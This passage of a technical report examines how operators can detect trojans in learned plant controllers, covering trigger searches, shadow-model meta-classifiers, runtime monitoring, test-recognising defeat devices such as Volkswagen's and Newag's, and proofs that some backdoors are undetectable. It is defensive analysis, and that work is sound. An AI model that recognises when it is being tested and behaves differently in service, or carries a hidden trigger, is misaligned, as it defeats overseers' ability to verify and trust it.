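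The idea of a suspiciously small change is also harder to apply. A patch in the corner of a photograph doesn't turn a stop sign into another sign, so a classifier that reacts to it is wrong. In a plant, every reading may matter. If the outdoor temperature rises from 15 °C to 35 °C, the fan speed should change, whatever the other nine readings are. The result on handwritten digits would be the normal case for a controller, because a large enough change to the input should change the output. AEVA's peaks don't help either, because the smallest change that alters a clean controller's fan speed may also be a change to just one reading.

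Some parts carry over. Fixing four of the ten readings at chosen values is the same operation as stamping a patch on a picture, and there are only 210 ways to choose four readings from ten. Continuous outputs can also vary gradually, as probabilities do, so the tester doesn't need AEVA's workaround for label-only outputs.

Guo and Huang tested several of the older methods on three Atari games, where the controller picks from a short list of actions that resemble classes. They measured how well each method flagged individual moments when the trojan was active. STRIP, which disturbs an input and flags it if the output hardly changes, had a mean AUROC of 0.900 on trained trojans. On hard-coded trojans, which are written as code rather than learned by the network, STRIP fell to 0.482 and B3D scored 0.500. So the older methods can fail on hard-coded trojans even when the controller picks from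 a short list of actions.

### A search for extreme reactions

A controller needs a different test, such as a search for small input changes that cause extreme output changes. What follows is only a proposal. For a state $s$ from the logs, the tester could look for the largest jump

$$
J(s) = \max_{|\delta_i|\le a_i}\lVert\pi(s+\delta)-\pi(s)\rVert,
$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the readings, $a_i$ is the stated accuracy of sensor $i$, and the commands are percentages of their ranges. If a shift of 0.1 °C takes the pump from 60% to a stop, somebody ought to explain why. A simple version moves each reading up and down once, which takes 21 queries per state including the original. For 10,000 logged states, that makes 210,000 queries, or 2.4 days on the device and 21 seconds on a copy.

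This version reveals a trojan only if a logged state lies at the edge of the trigger. Larger changes can find triggers further from the logged states, but they don't reduce the number of queries needed to find rare ones. Suppose the trigger needs three readings in windows 5% wide, and the trojan doesn't respond to partial matches. The tester starts from a random state and sweeps each of the ten readings through 20 values, using 200 queries. The sweep hits the trigger only if at least two of the three readings are already in their windows, which is true of one state in 138. Finding the trigger this way takes about 27,600 queries on average, compared with 8,000 for plain random testing. But a sweep lets the tester recognise a moderately wrong command by comparing it with the controller's answers to nearly identical readings.

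If the trojan does respond to partial matches, the tester can adapt the search from DeBackdoor. Each step would add a reading to the candidate trigger, remove one or shift a value, and then try the candidate on 32 different logged states. A candidate would score well if it moved the commands far from normal and made them nearly the same in all 32 states, as would happen if the trojan forced a particular command. There are no classes to go through one by one, so 10,000 steps take 320,000 queries in total, or under four days on the device.

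The score would miss some trojans. Younesi and colleagues' robot trojan multiplied the normal wheel speeds by a factor, so its outputs still varied with the situation. A tester could also look for a constant ratio to the normal command. Clean controllers will also produce some high scores. On a very hot day, for example, all three speeds may reach 100% whatever the other readings are. The plant's old rule-based controller can again serve as the baseline.

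### Comparing the controller with shadow models

Another approach tries to learn what trojaned controllers have in common, without looking for the trigger. Meta Neural Trojan Detection, as Popovic and colleagues describe it, trains a collection of clean and trojaned networks and then trains a meta-classifier, which is a further network that tells the two kinds apart. In the black-box version, the tester sends all of them the same queries $q_1,\dots,q_m$ and records the answers of shadow model $j$ as one long list:

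$$
v_j = \bigl(\pi_j(q_1),\,\pi_j(q_2),\,\dots,\,\pi_j(q_m)\bigr).
$$

Each controller answers 500 queries with three commands each, so a list of 1,500 numbers represents it. From this list, the meta-classifier estimates the probability that the controller contains a trojan. Judging the suspect controller then takes 500 queries, which the cooling plant's device answers in a little over eight minutes.

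None of those queries has to hit the trigger, because the method relies on traces that planting a trojan may leave in a controller's ordinary behaviour, such as the leakage around the trigger in Younesi and colleagues' robot. A hand-written switch leaves no such traces. If all 500 queries miss its trigger, the controller answers exactly as the normal policy would, and no meta-classifier can tell the two apart from those answers.

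An operator with a plant simulator could build a meta-classifier as follows:

1. Train 200 clean controllers, varying the random seed, the network size, the training algorithm and the weight that the reward gives to saving energy.
2. Train 200 trojaned controllers with the same variety. Vary the readings in the trigger, the width of the windows and the harmful commands, and check that each trojan works and stays hidden without its trigger.
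3. Choose the queries. Some should come from the logs and others from unusual conditions, where training constrained the controllers less. A program can adjust the queries to separate the two kinds of shadow model more clearly.
4. Train the meta-classifier on three quarters of the shadow models and measure its errors on the rest.
5. Repeat the fourth step while leaving out one whole type of trojan or one training algorithm, and measure the errors on what was left out.

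If each controller takes an hour to train, training 400 of them takes about 17 days on one machine. The last step matters most, because the vendor's controller will differ from all the shadow models in ways the operator can't see.

Popovic and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch spoiled the method in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition with trojaned image classifiers, because the shadow models didn't resemble the competition's trojaned networks closely enough. An operator would face a bigger mismatch, since the vendor may have used a different simulator, a different reward and data from other plants.

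The meta-classifier could end up measuring the vendor's priorities instead of detecting a trojan. Suppose that trojaned shadow models run the pump half a percentage point faster than clean ones on mild nights, and that the meta-classifier relies on this difference. If the vendor gave less weight to saving energy, its clean controller might run the pump three points faster on the same nights, and the meta-classifier would report a trojan. If the vendor gave more weight to saving energy, a trojaned controller could run the pump slowly enough to pass.

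The tester can check whether the suspect controller's outputs are about as close to those of the nearest shadow model as the shadow models' outputs are to each other. If they are much further away, the meta-classifier's verdict is unreliable, even if it reports 99% confidence. The tester could also train shadow models to imitate the suspect's outputs under ordinary conditions, so that they share the vendor's priorities, and then plant trojans in half of them. But the supposedly clean imitations would also copy any traces that a trojan had left in those outputs, and the meta-classifier relies on those traces. It would be better to get the vendor's training recipe, or several controllers that the same vendor trained for other plants.

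### Watching for unfamiliar commands in service

PolicyGuard (Guo and Huang, 2026) monitors a controller while it runs. The method learns the controller's normal behavior and flags any step where the combination of readings and command looks unusual.

It measures unfamiliarity with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance along with each prediction. The variance is small near the examples used to fit the model and grows with distance from them. In the simplest case, with one stored example at distance $d$ and no noise, it is

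$$
\operatorname{Var} = 1-e^{-d^2/\gamma^2},
$$

where $\gamma$ is the distance over which the model treats two situations as similar. At a tenth of that distance the variance is 0.01, and at twice the distance it is 0.98. PolicyGuard uses up to 600 representative points and a longer formula, but the principle is the same.

Guo and Huang collected 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps in an environment without triggers. At one command per second, the cooling plant would need up to 46 days to produce that much data. A recurrent network, which has memory, condenses the readings and commands up to each step into a short list of numbers. The Gaussian process then learns to predict the episode's final reward from these lists. An operator would therefore need a performance figure for the normal runs, such as energy use, but wouldn't have to define what damage looks like.

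The model works on complete episodes, but during deployment the current episode hasn't finished, so PolicyGuard joins the history so far to the endings of stored normal episodes. It calculates the variance for each combination, averages the middle half of the values, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Performance was best with more than 64 endings.

The tests used three Atari games with a small patch as the trigger and four two-player games in which the opponent's moves activated the trojan. PolicyGuard's mean AUROC was 0.856 for the patches and 0.859 for the moves, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered step gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen normal step about 86% of the time. On hard-coded trojans, the means were 0.868 and 0.878. These are no lower, as one would expect, because the monitor relies on what the controller does after the trigger and doesn't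 depend on how the attacker built the trojan.

The evaluation used only the first four steps after the trojan activated. The trojans typically needed at least seven harmful steps to lose an Atari game and ten to lose a two-player game, so an alarm within those four steps would come before the loss. SHINE, the closest competitor on hard-coded trojans, scored 0.826 and 0.810, and it has to wait for the episode to end.

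An AUROC of 0.86 is still far too low for a plant. Against a newer attack called Q-Inception, PolicyGuard flagged 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, but also about 10% of normal steps. At that rate, the cooling plant's monitor would flag about 8,600 normal commands a day. An operator could set the alarm to sound only when at least 30 of the last 60 commands look unfamiliar. If errors at different steps were independent, this rule would almost never give a false alarm and would almost always catch a trojan within a minute, while the water takes about seven minutes to overheat after the compressor stops. But errors won't be independent, because conditions on an unusual afternoon stay unusual for hours. The operator therefore has to measure the real false-alarm rate by running the monitor on logs that were not used to fit it.

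Much of what looks unfamiliar will be harmless. The first heatwave after installation, a failing sensor or a new setpoint could all raise the variance. A controller that the vendor retrains daily, like the one in Luo and colleagues' chiller experiments, may need a new model every day. Guo and Huang also note that the method needs a clean environment for its reference data, has no built-in response to an alarm, and has only been tested in simulation. If the trigger occurred during the reference period, the model could learn the harmful commands as normal behaviour.

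An attacker might also choose harmful commands that look familiar. Guo and Huang tried this in two of the two-player games, adjusting the trojan's actions until their uncertainty matched that of normal play. The trojan didn't work until it made up more than 40% of the training data, and above that level the controller's normal play got worse and its uncertainty rose. This is encouraging, but a game-playing agent has to do something quite odd to lose within a few steps. A cooling controller could do harm by running the pump slightly too slowly all summer, and each command might be close to a normal one.

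PolicyGuard can't rule out a trojan before a controller is installed, because it can't detect one that is dormant. A year without an alarm means that any trigger probably hasn't occurred, or that the monitor missed it, so the operator still doesn't know whether a trojan is present.

### Why most alarms can be false

As with a guided search, most alarms from these tests can be false if few controllers contain trojans. If a share $p$ of controllers is trojaned, the test detects a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, then the probability that an alarm is real is

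$$
\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}.
$$

The table applies this to 10,000 controllers, assuming a test that does as well on plant controllers as AEVA did on CIFAR-10, detecting 91.7% of trojans and wrongly flagging 4.6% of clean controllers. If one controller in 1,000 has a trojan, the test catches about nine of the ten trojaned controllers but also flags about 460 of the 9,990 clean ones.

| Share trojaned | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
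|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 917 | 414 | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 92 | 455 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 460 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 460 | 0.2% |

Nobody knows which row applies to plant controllers. There is no publicly documented case at a working plant, so the true share could be below the last row. It could also be much higher for a vendor that an attacker has broken into.

For half the alarms to be real at one trojan in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. By the 3/m rule, demonstrating a rate that low would require testing about 3,270 clean controllers without a single false alarm. At an hour of training each, one machine would need 136 days to train them. Published evaluations are much smaller. One set of DeBackdoor's tests used 125 clean networks for each combination of attack and data set. Even zero false alarms on 125 networks is consistent with a false-alarm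 rate as high as 2.4%. At that rate, 24 out of 25 alarms would be false, even if the test caught every trojan.

If AEVA's rates hold, a passed test lowers the probability of a trojan from one in 1,000 to about one in 11,500. But the 91.7% detection rate comes from four known attacks on image classifiers. An attacker who designs a trojan to evade the test could push that rate close to zero, and a pass would then barely lower the probability.

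A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent alarms with the same error rates would raise the probability of a trojan from 2% to 28%. Two tests that compare the suspect with the same shadow models aren't independent, because a vendor with unusual training methods would set off both. A meta-classifier followed by a search for a working trigger is a better pair. The meta-classifier needs only minutes on the device. If the search succeeds, it gives the operator an input to replay in front of the vendor.

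## Controllers that behave differently when tested

A controller that can detect when it is being tested can pass all the tests described so far and still do harm in service. If its harmful mode switches on only when it detects that it is running a real plant, the trigger probability ε is zero in every test. Srivastava's lower bound on the tester's error, (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, is then δL/4 for any number of queries m, so more queries don't help.

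A test result carries over to service to the extent that the two look alike to the controller. Let $P$ be the distribution of everything the controller receives in half an hour of testing, including what its memory holds at the start, and $Q$ the same for half an hour of service. For any harmful behaviour $B$,

$$
\left|\Pr\nolimits_{Q}(B)-\Pr\nolimits_{P}(B)\right| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),
$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. It has a practical meaning. If somebody sees half an hour of inputs and guesses whether they came from a test or from service, with both equally common, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. If that is 52%, then TV is 0.04, and the harmful behaviour can be at most 4 percentage points more common in service than in the test. If the guesser is always right, the test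 guarantees nothing about service.

### What can give a test away

A policy that receives only the cooling plant's ten readings can detect a test only from those readings. But the vendor normally delivers the policy inside a device with other software, which may have access to much more information.

| Cue | Typical acceptance test | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Date | A few weeks around delivery | Years afterwards |
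| Running hours | Under 100 | Up to 8,760 more each year |
| Location | Vendor's premises or a laboratory | The plant |
| Network connections | One test computer | Building management system, data logger, other controllers |
| Shape of the inputs | Published steps and ramps, or random values | Weather, daily load patterns, sensor noise |

A controller can cheat on tests without recognizing them accurately, as long as it avoids mistaking a test for normal use. If it mistakes normal use for a test, it just behaves well when nobody is checking. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes an example from General Motors. From 1991 to 1995, its Cadillacs used a running air conditioner as the sign that no emissions test was in progress, because laboratories tested with the air conditioning off. Turning it on made the fuel mixture richer, which cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon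 monoxide above the limit. The cars ran on the cleaner settings whenever drivers left it off, but the company still avoided detection for years before eventually paying an $11 million fine.

The two cases below also concern conventional vendor software. Neither involved a learned controller.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on American roads. The team fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them over five routes in California, covering motorways, cities and hills (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They checked beforehand that none of the cars had stored fault codes.

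On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. On a chassis dynamometer, which holds a car in place while its wheels turn, the first two cars averaged 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, well under the limit of about 0.043. The first car therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

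These black-box tests revealed a large gap but not its cause. Hills, traffic and driving style all affect emissions, and even the third car did badly in the hills. On a long trip to Washington State, emissions from the car with the 5-to-20-fold excess averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. The team drove with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones, so cold engines did not cause the gap. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars and did not accuse anybody of cheating.

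WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its notice of violation in September 2015, 16 months after the report. Volkswagen then admitted that 11 million of its diesel vehicles contained the software, according to Scientific American.

Contag and colleagues directly analysed the code of engine controllers made by Bosch. They obtained firmware (the device's built-in software) from Volkswagen's repair portal and from car enthusiasts, along with Bosch's technical documents. They could not be completely sure that the enthusiasts' files were authentic, but they checked that key parts of the documents matched the code.

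Under a broad range of starting conditions, the software began in the mode meant for emissions tests and left it when the drive no longer looked like a test. Later versions compared the distance covered since the start with stored profiles of official test cycles. By 2009 there were ten profiles, and the newest of these also used the steering wheel. The result went into a single signal, innocuously named "acoustic condition", which could change fuel injection and exhaust gas recirculation, among other things.

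No emissions measurement could have revealed that signal, the test cycles it was built around, or how it developed over the years. In the code, Contag and colleagues also found strong evidence that Bosch wrote the mechanism and that Volkswagen enabled it by setting the values, and no sign that carmakers wrote any of the code. A plant operator could face a similar arrangement if its vendor buys the controller's software from another company.

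The researchers then wrote a program that looks for comparisons with known test cycles, and found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 firmware images. Even with access to the code, the program can find only the kind of mechanism it was designed to find. In a Fiat 500X, the researchers found a different kind by hand. It used a timer to clean one of the exhaust catalysts less often once the engine had run for about 27 minutes. Bosch's documents for that car labelled the two sets of cleaning rules "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". A week before the first public accusation, Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged a defeat device when the paper appeared.

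### How emissions tests changed

European approval tests were especially easy to recognise. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) explains that the EU used a single laboratory driving cycle when the scandal broke. American regulators also used laboratory cycles, but ICCT (2015) describes stronger checks. The regulators retested about 15% of vehicles themselves, tested cars already in use, selected partly at random, and could demand tests of cars straight from the assembly line. In the EU, only some member states checked cars in use, and failures had no legal consequences.

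The EU's main change was to move part of the test onto the road, where a car doesn't follow a fixed speed profile that its software could store in advance. According to ICCT (2014), a European Commission working group was already preparing this change before the scandal. New models have had to pass an on-road test since September 2017.

A gap between laboratory and road results can be hard to interpret. The British, German and French governments road-tested almost 150 diesel models, and about 90% exceeded the emissions limit they had met in the laboratory, by an average factor of more than six, the University of Michigan reports. Many manufacturers answered that their software fell under legal exemptions. American law, for instance, allows a car to reduce its emission controls when this protects the engine from damage. An operator who finds that a cooling controller behaves differently on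 the test bench may hear the same defence, and it may be true.

### Newag's trains

In 2022, several Impuls trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag would not start after maintenance at SPS, an independent repair company. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), engineers could find nothing wrong with the trains, so SPS called in Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, as a last resort.

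According to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*, Dragon Sector found code that counted how long a train had stood idle and locked it after ten days. Later software raised the limit to 21 days and also used GPS to check whether the train was near a known workshop. One batch of trains switched off when passing through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, stranding passengers. RAILTARGET reports another function meant to stop a train after a million kilometres. Dragon Sector's account includes three cues from the table above: elapsed time, location and use.

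Newag denies all this and has suggested that hackers added any such code. Dragon Sector replied, in a statement carried by Railway Technology, that it had not changed the controllers' code and that every train still ran the original software. According to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*, Newag told the Polish Press Agency that an audit it commissioned from an expert at a research institution did not confirm the mechanisms. Several operators support Dragon Sector's account, according to Gizmodo, and one of them, SKM Warszawa, recorded a matching lock-up. The operators' experience is useful evidence because they neither built the trains nor repaired the ones at SPS.

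No court appears to have settled the dispute. Newag is suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector in Warsaw for about 6.45 million złoty, over alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition, and in Gdańsk for about 5.1 million, over damage to its reputation and related claims. The two sums come to more than $3 million. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) adds that Poland's competition authority opened an inquiry into Newag's market practices. Krechetov and Savenkova, in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, report that prosecutors took up the case as well and that SPS was preparing a counterclaim. As of May 2026, the lawsuits were still pending, and Newag was asking parliament to lift the immunity of a member who had spoken publicly about the trains. (What the law lets an owner do with a vendor's code is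 a separate question.)

Before anyone read the code, the trains' behaviour had already made bad repairs an unlikely explanation. Newag had blamed faulty work by SPS, but two trains that were still waiting to go there locked up in exactly the same way. The behaviour did not suggest that the code counted idle days, much less that it also checked the train's location.

An owner who suspected the counter could have tested for it without seeing any code, by parking a working train for two weeks. A tester without that suspicion could have sent the controller 86,400 readings a day and never hit the trigger, which requires the train to stand still. The same two-week test would have missed the counter once its limit changed from 10 days to 21, so a result would have applied only to the software version on the train tested. Reading the code gives the counter's exact limit in each version, although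 the conflicting audit shows that two analyses of code can also reach different results.

### Testing for software doping

Computer scientists use the term "software doping" for hidden functions that serve the manufacturer at the expense of the owner or the public. *Is your software on dope?* (2017) proposes a hierarchy of formal definitions of clean software, and *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) develops tests for devices whose code is secret. D'Argenio, Biewer, Hermanns and colleagues have led this work.

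A definition of a clean controller that considers only the official test is too weak. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) describes an engine controller that doses its exhaust cleaner properly during laboratory tests and differently at other times. If the laboratory tests are the only standard inputs, this controller counts as clean, even though its developers programmed it to cheat.

Robust cleanness fixes this by also covering inputs close to the standard ones. Let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the readings in a standard test and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ the resulting commands. Let $s'_1, s'_2, \dots$ be any other sequence of readings, with commands $a'_1, a'_2, \dots$. For a controller that always gives the same answer to the same sequence, the definition requires that at every step $t$,

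$$
\text{if } d_{\text{in}}(s_j,s'_j)\le\kappa_{\text{in}} \text{ for all } j\le t, \quad\text{then}\quad d_{\text{out}}(a_t,a'_t)\le\kappa_{\text{out}}.
$$

Here $d_{\text{in}}$ measures the distance between two sets of readings, and $d_{\text{out}}$ measures the distance between two sets of commands. The operator and vendor agree on the tolerances $\kappa_{\text{in}}$ and $\kappa_{\text{out}}$ beforehand. If the new readings have so far stayed within $\kappa_{\text{in}}$ of those in the standard test, the current commands must be within $\kappa_{\text{out}}$ of the standard commands. Once the readings stray further than that, the definition no longer restricts the commands.

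In a 30-minute acceptance test for the cooling plant, for example, the outdoor temperature might rise smoothly from 25 °C to 30 °C. The tester records all the readings, then sends them again with small changes to the outdoor temperature. The input distance is the largest change in any reading, as a percentage of its sensor's range, which is 65 °C for the outdoor sensor. The output distance is the largest change in any of the three speeds. With tolerances of 2% for inputs and 5 percentage points for outputs, the results at minute 15 might be as follows.

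| Run | Input distance | Compressor, pump, fan | Output distance | Result |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Standard test | 0 | 70%, 60%, 50% | 0 | Reference |
| 1 °C warmer throughout | 1.5% | 71%, 61%, 52% | 2 points | Pass |
| Temperature wobbles by up to 1 °C | 1.5% | 70%, 42%, 50% | 18 points | Violation |
| 5 °C warmer throughout | 7.7% | 78%, 66%, 64% | 14 points | No verdict |

The weather in the wobbling run was almost the same as in the standard test, so it's hard to see why the pump should slow down by 18 points. One possible reason is that the controller detects the smooth rise of the official test. The run that was 5 °C warmer changed the commands almost as much, but it was outside the input tolerance, and a warmer day needs more cooling.

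The basic rule for random queries applies here too. If one in ten permitted variations would make the controller leave its test mode, testing 30 random variations has a 95% probability of revealing a violation and takes 15 hours on the device.

A cheating controller can recognise a test across a wider range of inputs than the input tolerance covers. One of Volkswagen's stored profiles was loose enough to match ten known test cycles, so a slightly altered version of any of them could still have matched. Raising the input tolerance would help, but the output tolerance would have to rise too, because clean controllers also react to larger changes in the weather. To choose both tolerances together, the operator could run the same variations on the plant's old rule-based controller or on clean shadow models and measure how much their commands change.

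Most of the input space stays untested. With a tolerance of 2% either way on ten readings, the regions around all 1,800 steps of the half-hour test cover less than one part in 50 billion of the possible combinations. A trigger that depends on six readings would almost certainly lie outside these regions. Comparing the controller only with itself also misses a trojan that affects the standard run and its neighbours equally.

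Small errors can also add up when the controller drives a simulated plant. Suppose the compressor runs 4 points too slowly, which the output tolerance allows, and cooling falls in proportion. With a heat load of 600 kW, the plant then removes about 34 kW too little, and its 20 tonnes of water warm by 0.8 °C in about half an hour, which is 2% of the range of a sensor that spans 40 °C. From then on, the readings are outside the input tolerance, and the controller can do anything without violating the definition. Feeding the controller recorded readings avoids this problem but doesn't show the water warming.

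A violation doesn't prove bad intent either, because a clean controller's commands also change abruptly when a second chiller starts. *Is your software on dope?* leaves intention out of its formal definitions. An operator who finds a violation should first ask the vendor for an explanation.

### Making a test harder to recognise

Standard tests are fixed and public so that an independent party can repeat them and check the result. In a random test, the tester draws the weather, heat load, starting time and length of each run after the vendor has delivered the controller. Anyone can still reproduce the run if the tester publishes the random seed afterwards. The inputs should resemble real operation, because a controller can identify a test from impossible readings as easily as from an official test sequence.

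ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emission control using only vehicle tests, and demonstrates it on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars. An operator can likewise keep testing a controller after installation, using a flow meter and thermometers that are not connected to the controller.

Testing whether a controller responds to clocks or identifiers can be stricter than the doping definition. The tester gives the controller the same readings twice, changing only the date, the running-hours counter, the serial number or the simulated network. If the controller has no legitimate use for that information and no random element, its commands should be identical, so the test needs no tolerance. Before the test, the vendor should list any legitimate uses, such as running equipment at night when electricity is cheaper.

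Testing every combination of 12 dates, 10 levels of running hours and 4 network set-ups takes 480 half-hour runs, or ten days, on the device. Covering every pair of settings takes only 120 runs, or two and a half days. A software copy could run all 480 combinations in under two minutes at 10,000 queries a second, if the vendor lets the tester set its clock. On the real device, the tester may be unable to set some counters, and the only way to test a month of idleness could be to leave a spare unit on a shelf for a month.

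An operator that buys several controllers can also pick one at random to test, as American regulators do with cars, so that the vendor doesn't know in advance which unit it will be. The operator can then withhold information the controller doesn't need. One Polish railway company disconnected the GPS receiver to get around the location check, iFixit reports. The cooling plant's controller needs neither its location nor an internet connection, and if both are missing in the test and in service, it can't use either to detect that it is being tested.

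The operator can check how recognisable a test is by training a classifier to tell half-hour stretches of test data from half-hour stretches of plant logs. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, the total variation distance (TV) between the two is about 0.9 or higher, and the test needs to be more realistic. An accuracy near 50% is less conclusive, because a different classifier might do better and the controller may have cues that aren't in the data.

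Replaying recorded plant data gives the controller the same readings in testing as in service. The tester sends a day of logged readings to the controller on a test bench and compares its commands with the ones it gave in service. The bench needs to reproduce the original timestamps and network messages, and the controller needs the same software version and initial memory. If the commands differ, something other than the readings affected them. At one command per second, a day of logs gives 86,400 comparisons and takes a day to replay on the device.

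Comparing the commands logged in normal operation with those produced on a test bench would be a good way to catch a controller like Volkswagen's, which used its harmful mode for much of normal driving. The logs would contain the harmful commands and the bench test would produce clean ones, provided that some cue still let the controller recognise the bench. If the bench is too realistic for the controller to recognise, the two sets of commands will match, but the harmful ones will now appear in the test, where the operator can look for them directly. In either case, a trojan whose trigger has never occurred stays hidden.

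## Proofs that some trojans cannot be found, and defences that do not need to find them

If standard cryptography is secure, an attacker can build a trojan whose trigger no tester could find in a realistic amount of computing time. An operator may still be able to make such a trojan harmless, because some defences don't require finding it.

### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give a precise meaning to "undetectable". An honest training procedure returns a clean controller $\pi$. An attacker's procedure returns a trojaned controller $\pi^{\dagger}$ and a secret key, with which its holder can turn any input into a nearby one that produces the output the holder wants. A tester $A$ receives one of the two controllers with black-box access and answers 1 if it believes the controller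 is trojaned. The trojan is black-box undetectable if every efficient tester satisfies

$$
\left|\Pr[A^{\pi^{\dagger}}=1]-\Pr[A^{\pi}=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).
$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, which grows with the length of the key. "Efficient" means that the tester runs in time at most polynomial in $n$, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. So an efficient tester who flags 5% of clean controllers will also flag about 5% of trojaned ones.

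They prove that if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add such a trojan to the output of any training procedure. Software updates already rely on digital signatures, which are numbers that prove who approved a message. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can forge one in a realistic time.

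The proof relies on the trojaned controller behaving exactly like the clean one unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester who efficiently found an input on which the two differ would therefore have forged a signature, which the theorem assumes is impossible. Guided searches and meta-classifiers get no evidence of the trojan from queries without a valid signature, because both controllers answer them identically. The same is true of a hand-written switch until a query triggers it.

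At a common security level, forging a signature takes about $2^{128}$ operations. A million software copies, each answering 10,000 queries a second, would need about $10^{21}$ years to answer that many queries.

The trojan is also non-replicable, meaning that somebody who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one. If the cooling plant's logs contained a triggered input, the operator could replay it in front of the vendor but couldn't use it to find others.

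Srivastava proves a similar result with a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. A random test query hits the trigger with probability $2^{-n}$, while the attacker can use the secret to send it every time. An efficient tester does only negligibly better than a coin toss at deciding whether a controller is trojaned.

Srivastava's theorem also requires that the tester can't compute the function in its easy direction, because a tester who could would be able to build a working trigger immediately. This trojan is therefore safe only while the controller stays sealed. With a signature trojan, reading the code might reveal that the controller checks for something, but it wouldn't help anyone produce an input that passes the check.

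### Trojans that the weights do not reveal

A trojan is white-box undetectable if the same inequality holds for testers who have the controller's full description. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one for a simple type of network, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the last layer learns from data. The attacker trains the network honestly on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a vendor's proof of honest training would have to cover those numbers too. Assuming that certain problems about high-dimensional grids of points are hard, no efficient tester can recognise the trojan, even with the weights and the training data. Cryptographers use the same assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

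This trojan has a weakness that the signature trojan lacks. Anyone who sees one input before and after the attacker alters it can activate the trojan on any other input.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training procedure, provided that the vendor obfuscates the network afterwards. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but is very hard to understand. An honest vendor might well do this to protect trade secrets. The result needs a strong form of obfuscation, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Still, an operator who obtains the weights should prefer an unobfuscated network.

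### No detector works against every trojan

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reach a negative conclusion about backdoor detection in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their argument does not rely on cryptographic assumptions, so it also applies to testers with unlimited computing time.

One impossibility proof covers an attacker who can only tamper with training data. A clean training set consists of $N$ examples from a distribution $P_0$. The attacker may replace some of them with examples from another distribution, $P_b$, before a standard algorithm trains the network. The detector receives the network's parameters and as many additional clean examples as it likes, and must decide whether the attacker tampered with the data. If an example can take infinitely many values, every detector has some pair $P_0$ and $P_b$ for which it does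 no better than guessing. This remains true even if the detector sees the training set and knows $P_0$ exactly.

If an example can take only $|\mathcal{X}|$ different values, a detector that works against every attacker is possible only if

$$
N \ge -\frac{\ell}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ell^2}{4}+(\beta|\mathcal{X}|-1)\,\ell}, \qquad \ell=\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}.
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. The total variation distance between the two distributions is at least $1-\beta$, so $\beta$ limits how much they may overlap.

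The birthday problem suggests where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all possible values, while the attacker's examples come from a randomly chosen tenth of those values. The two kinds of training set look the same until a value appears twice, which typically happens once the number of examples reaches about the square root of the number of values.

The minimum number of training examples depends heavily on the sensors' resolution, though having enough examples doesn't guarantee that a detector exists. Suppose the error rate is 5%, $\beta=0.1$, and only the cooling plant's ten readings count. If each reading can take 20 values, the minimum is 1.5 million examples, which the plant produces in under three weeks. If each reading can take 4,096 values, as with a 12-bit converter, the minimum is $5.5\times10^{17}$ examples, or about 17.5 billion years of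 operation.

The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds because each detector has its own blind spot, and no single trojan is shown to defeat them all. An attacker would therefore have to know which detector the operator uses. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific cases, and conclude that every method has to assume something about the attacker. Their definition also counts a network as trojaned if anyone altered its training data, even if the change had no effect. An operator who only wants to know whether the pumps might stop is asking a narrower and possibly easier question.

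### How hard the search is with the weights

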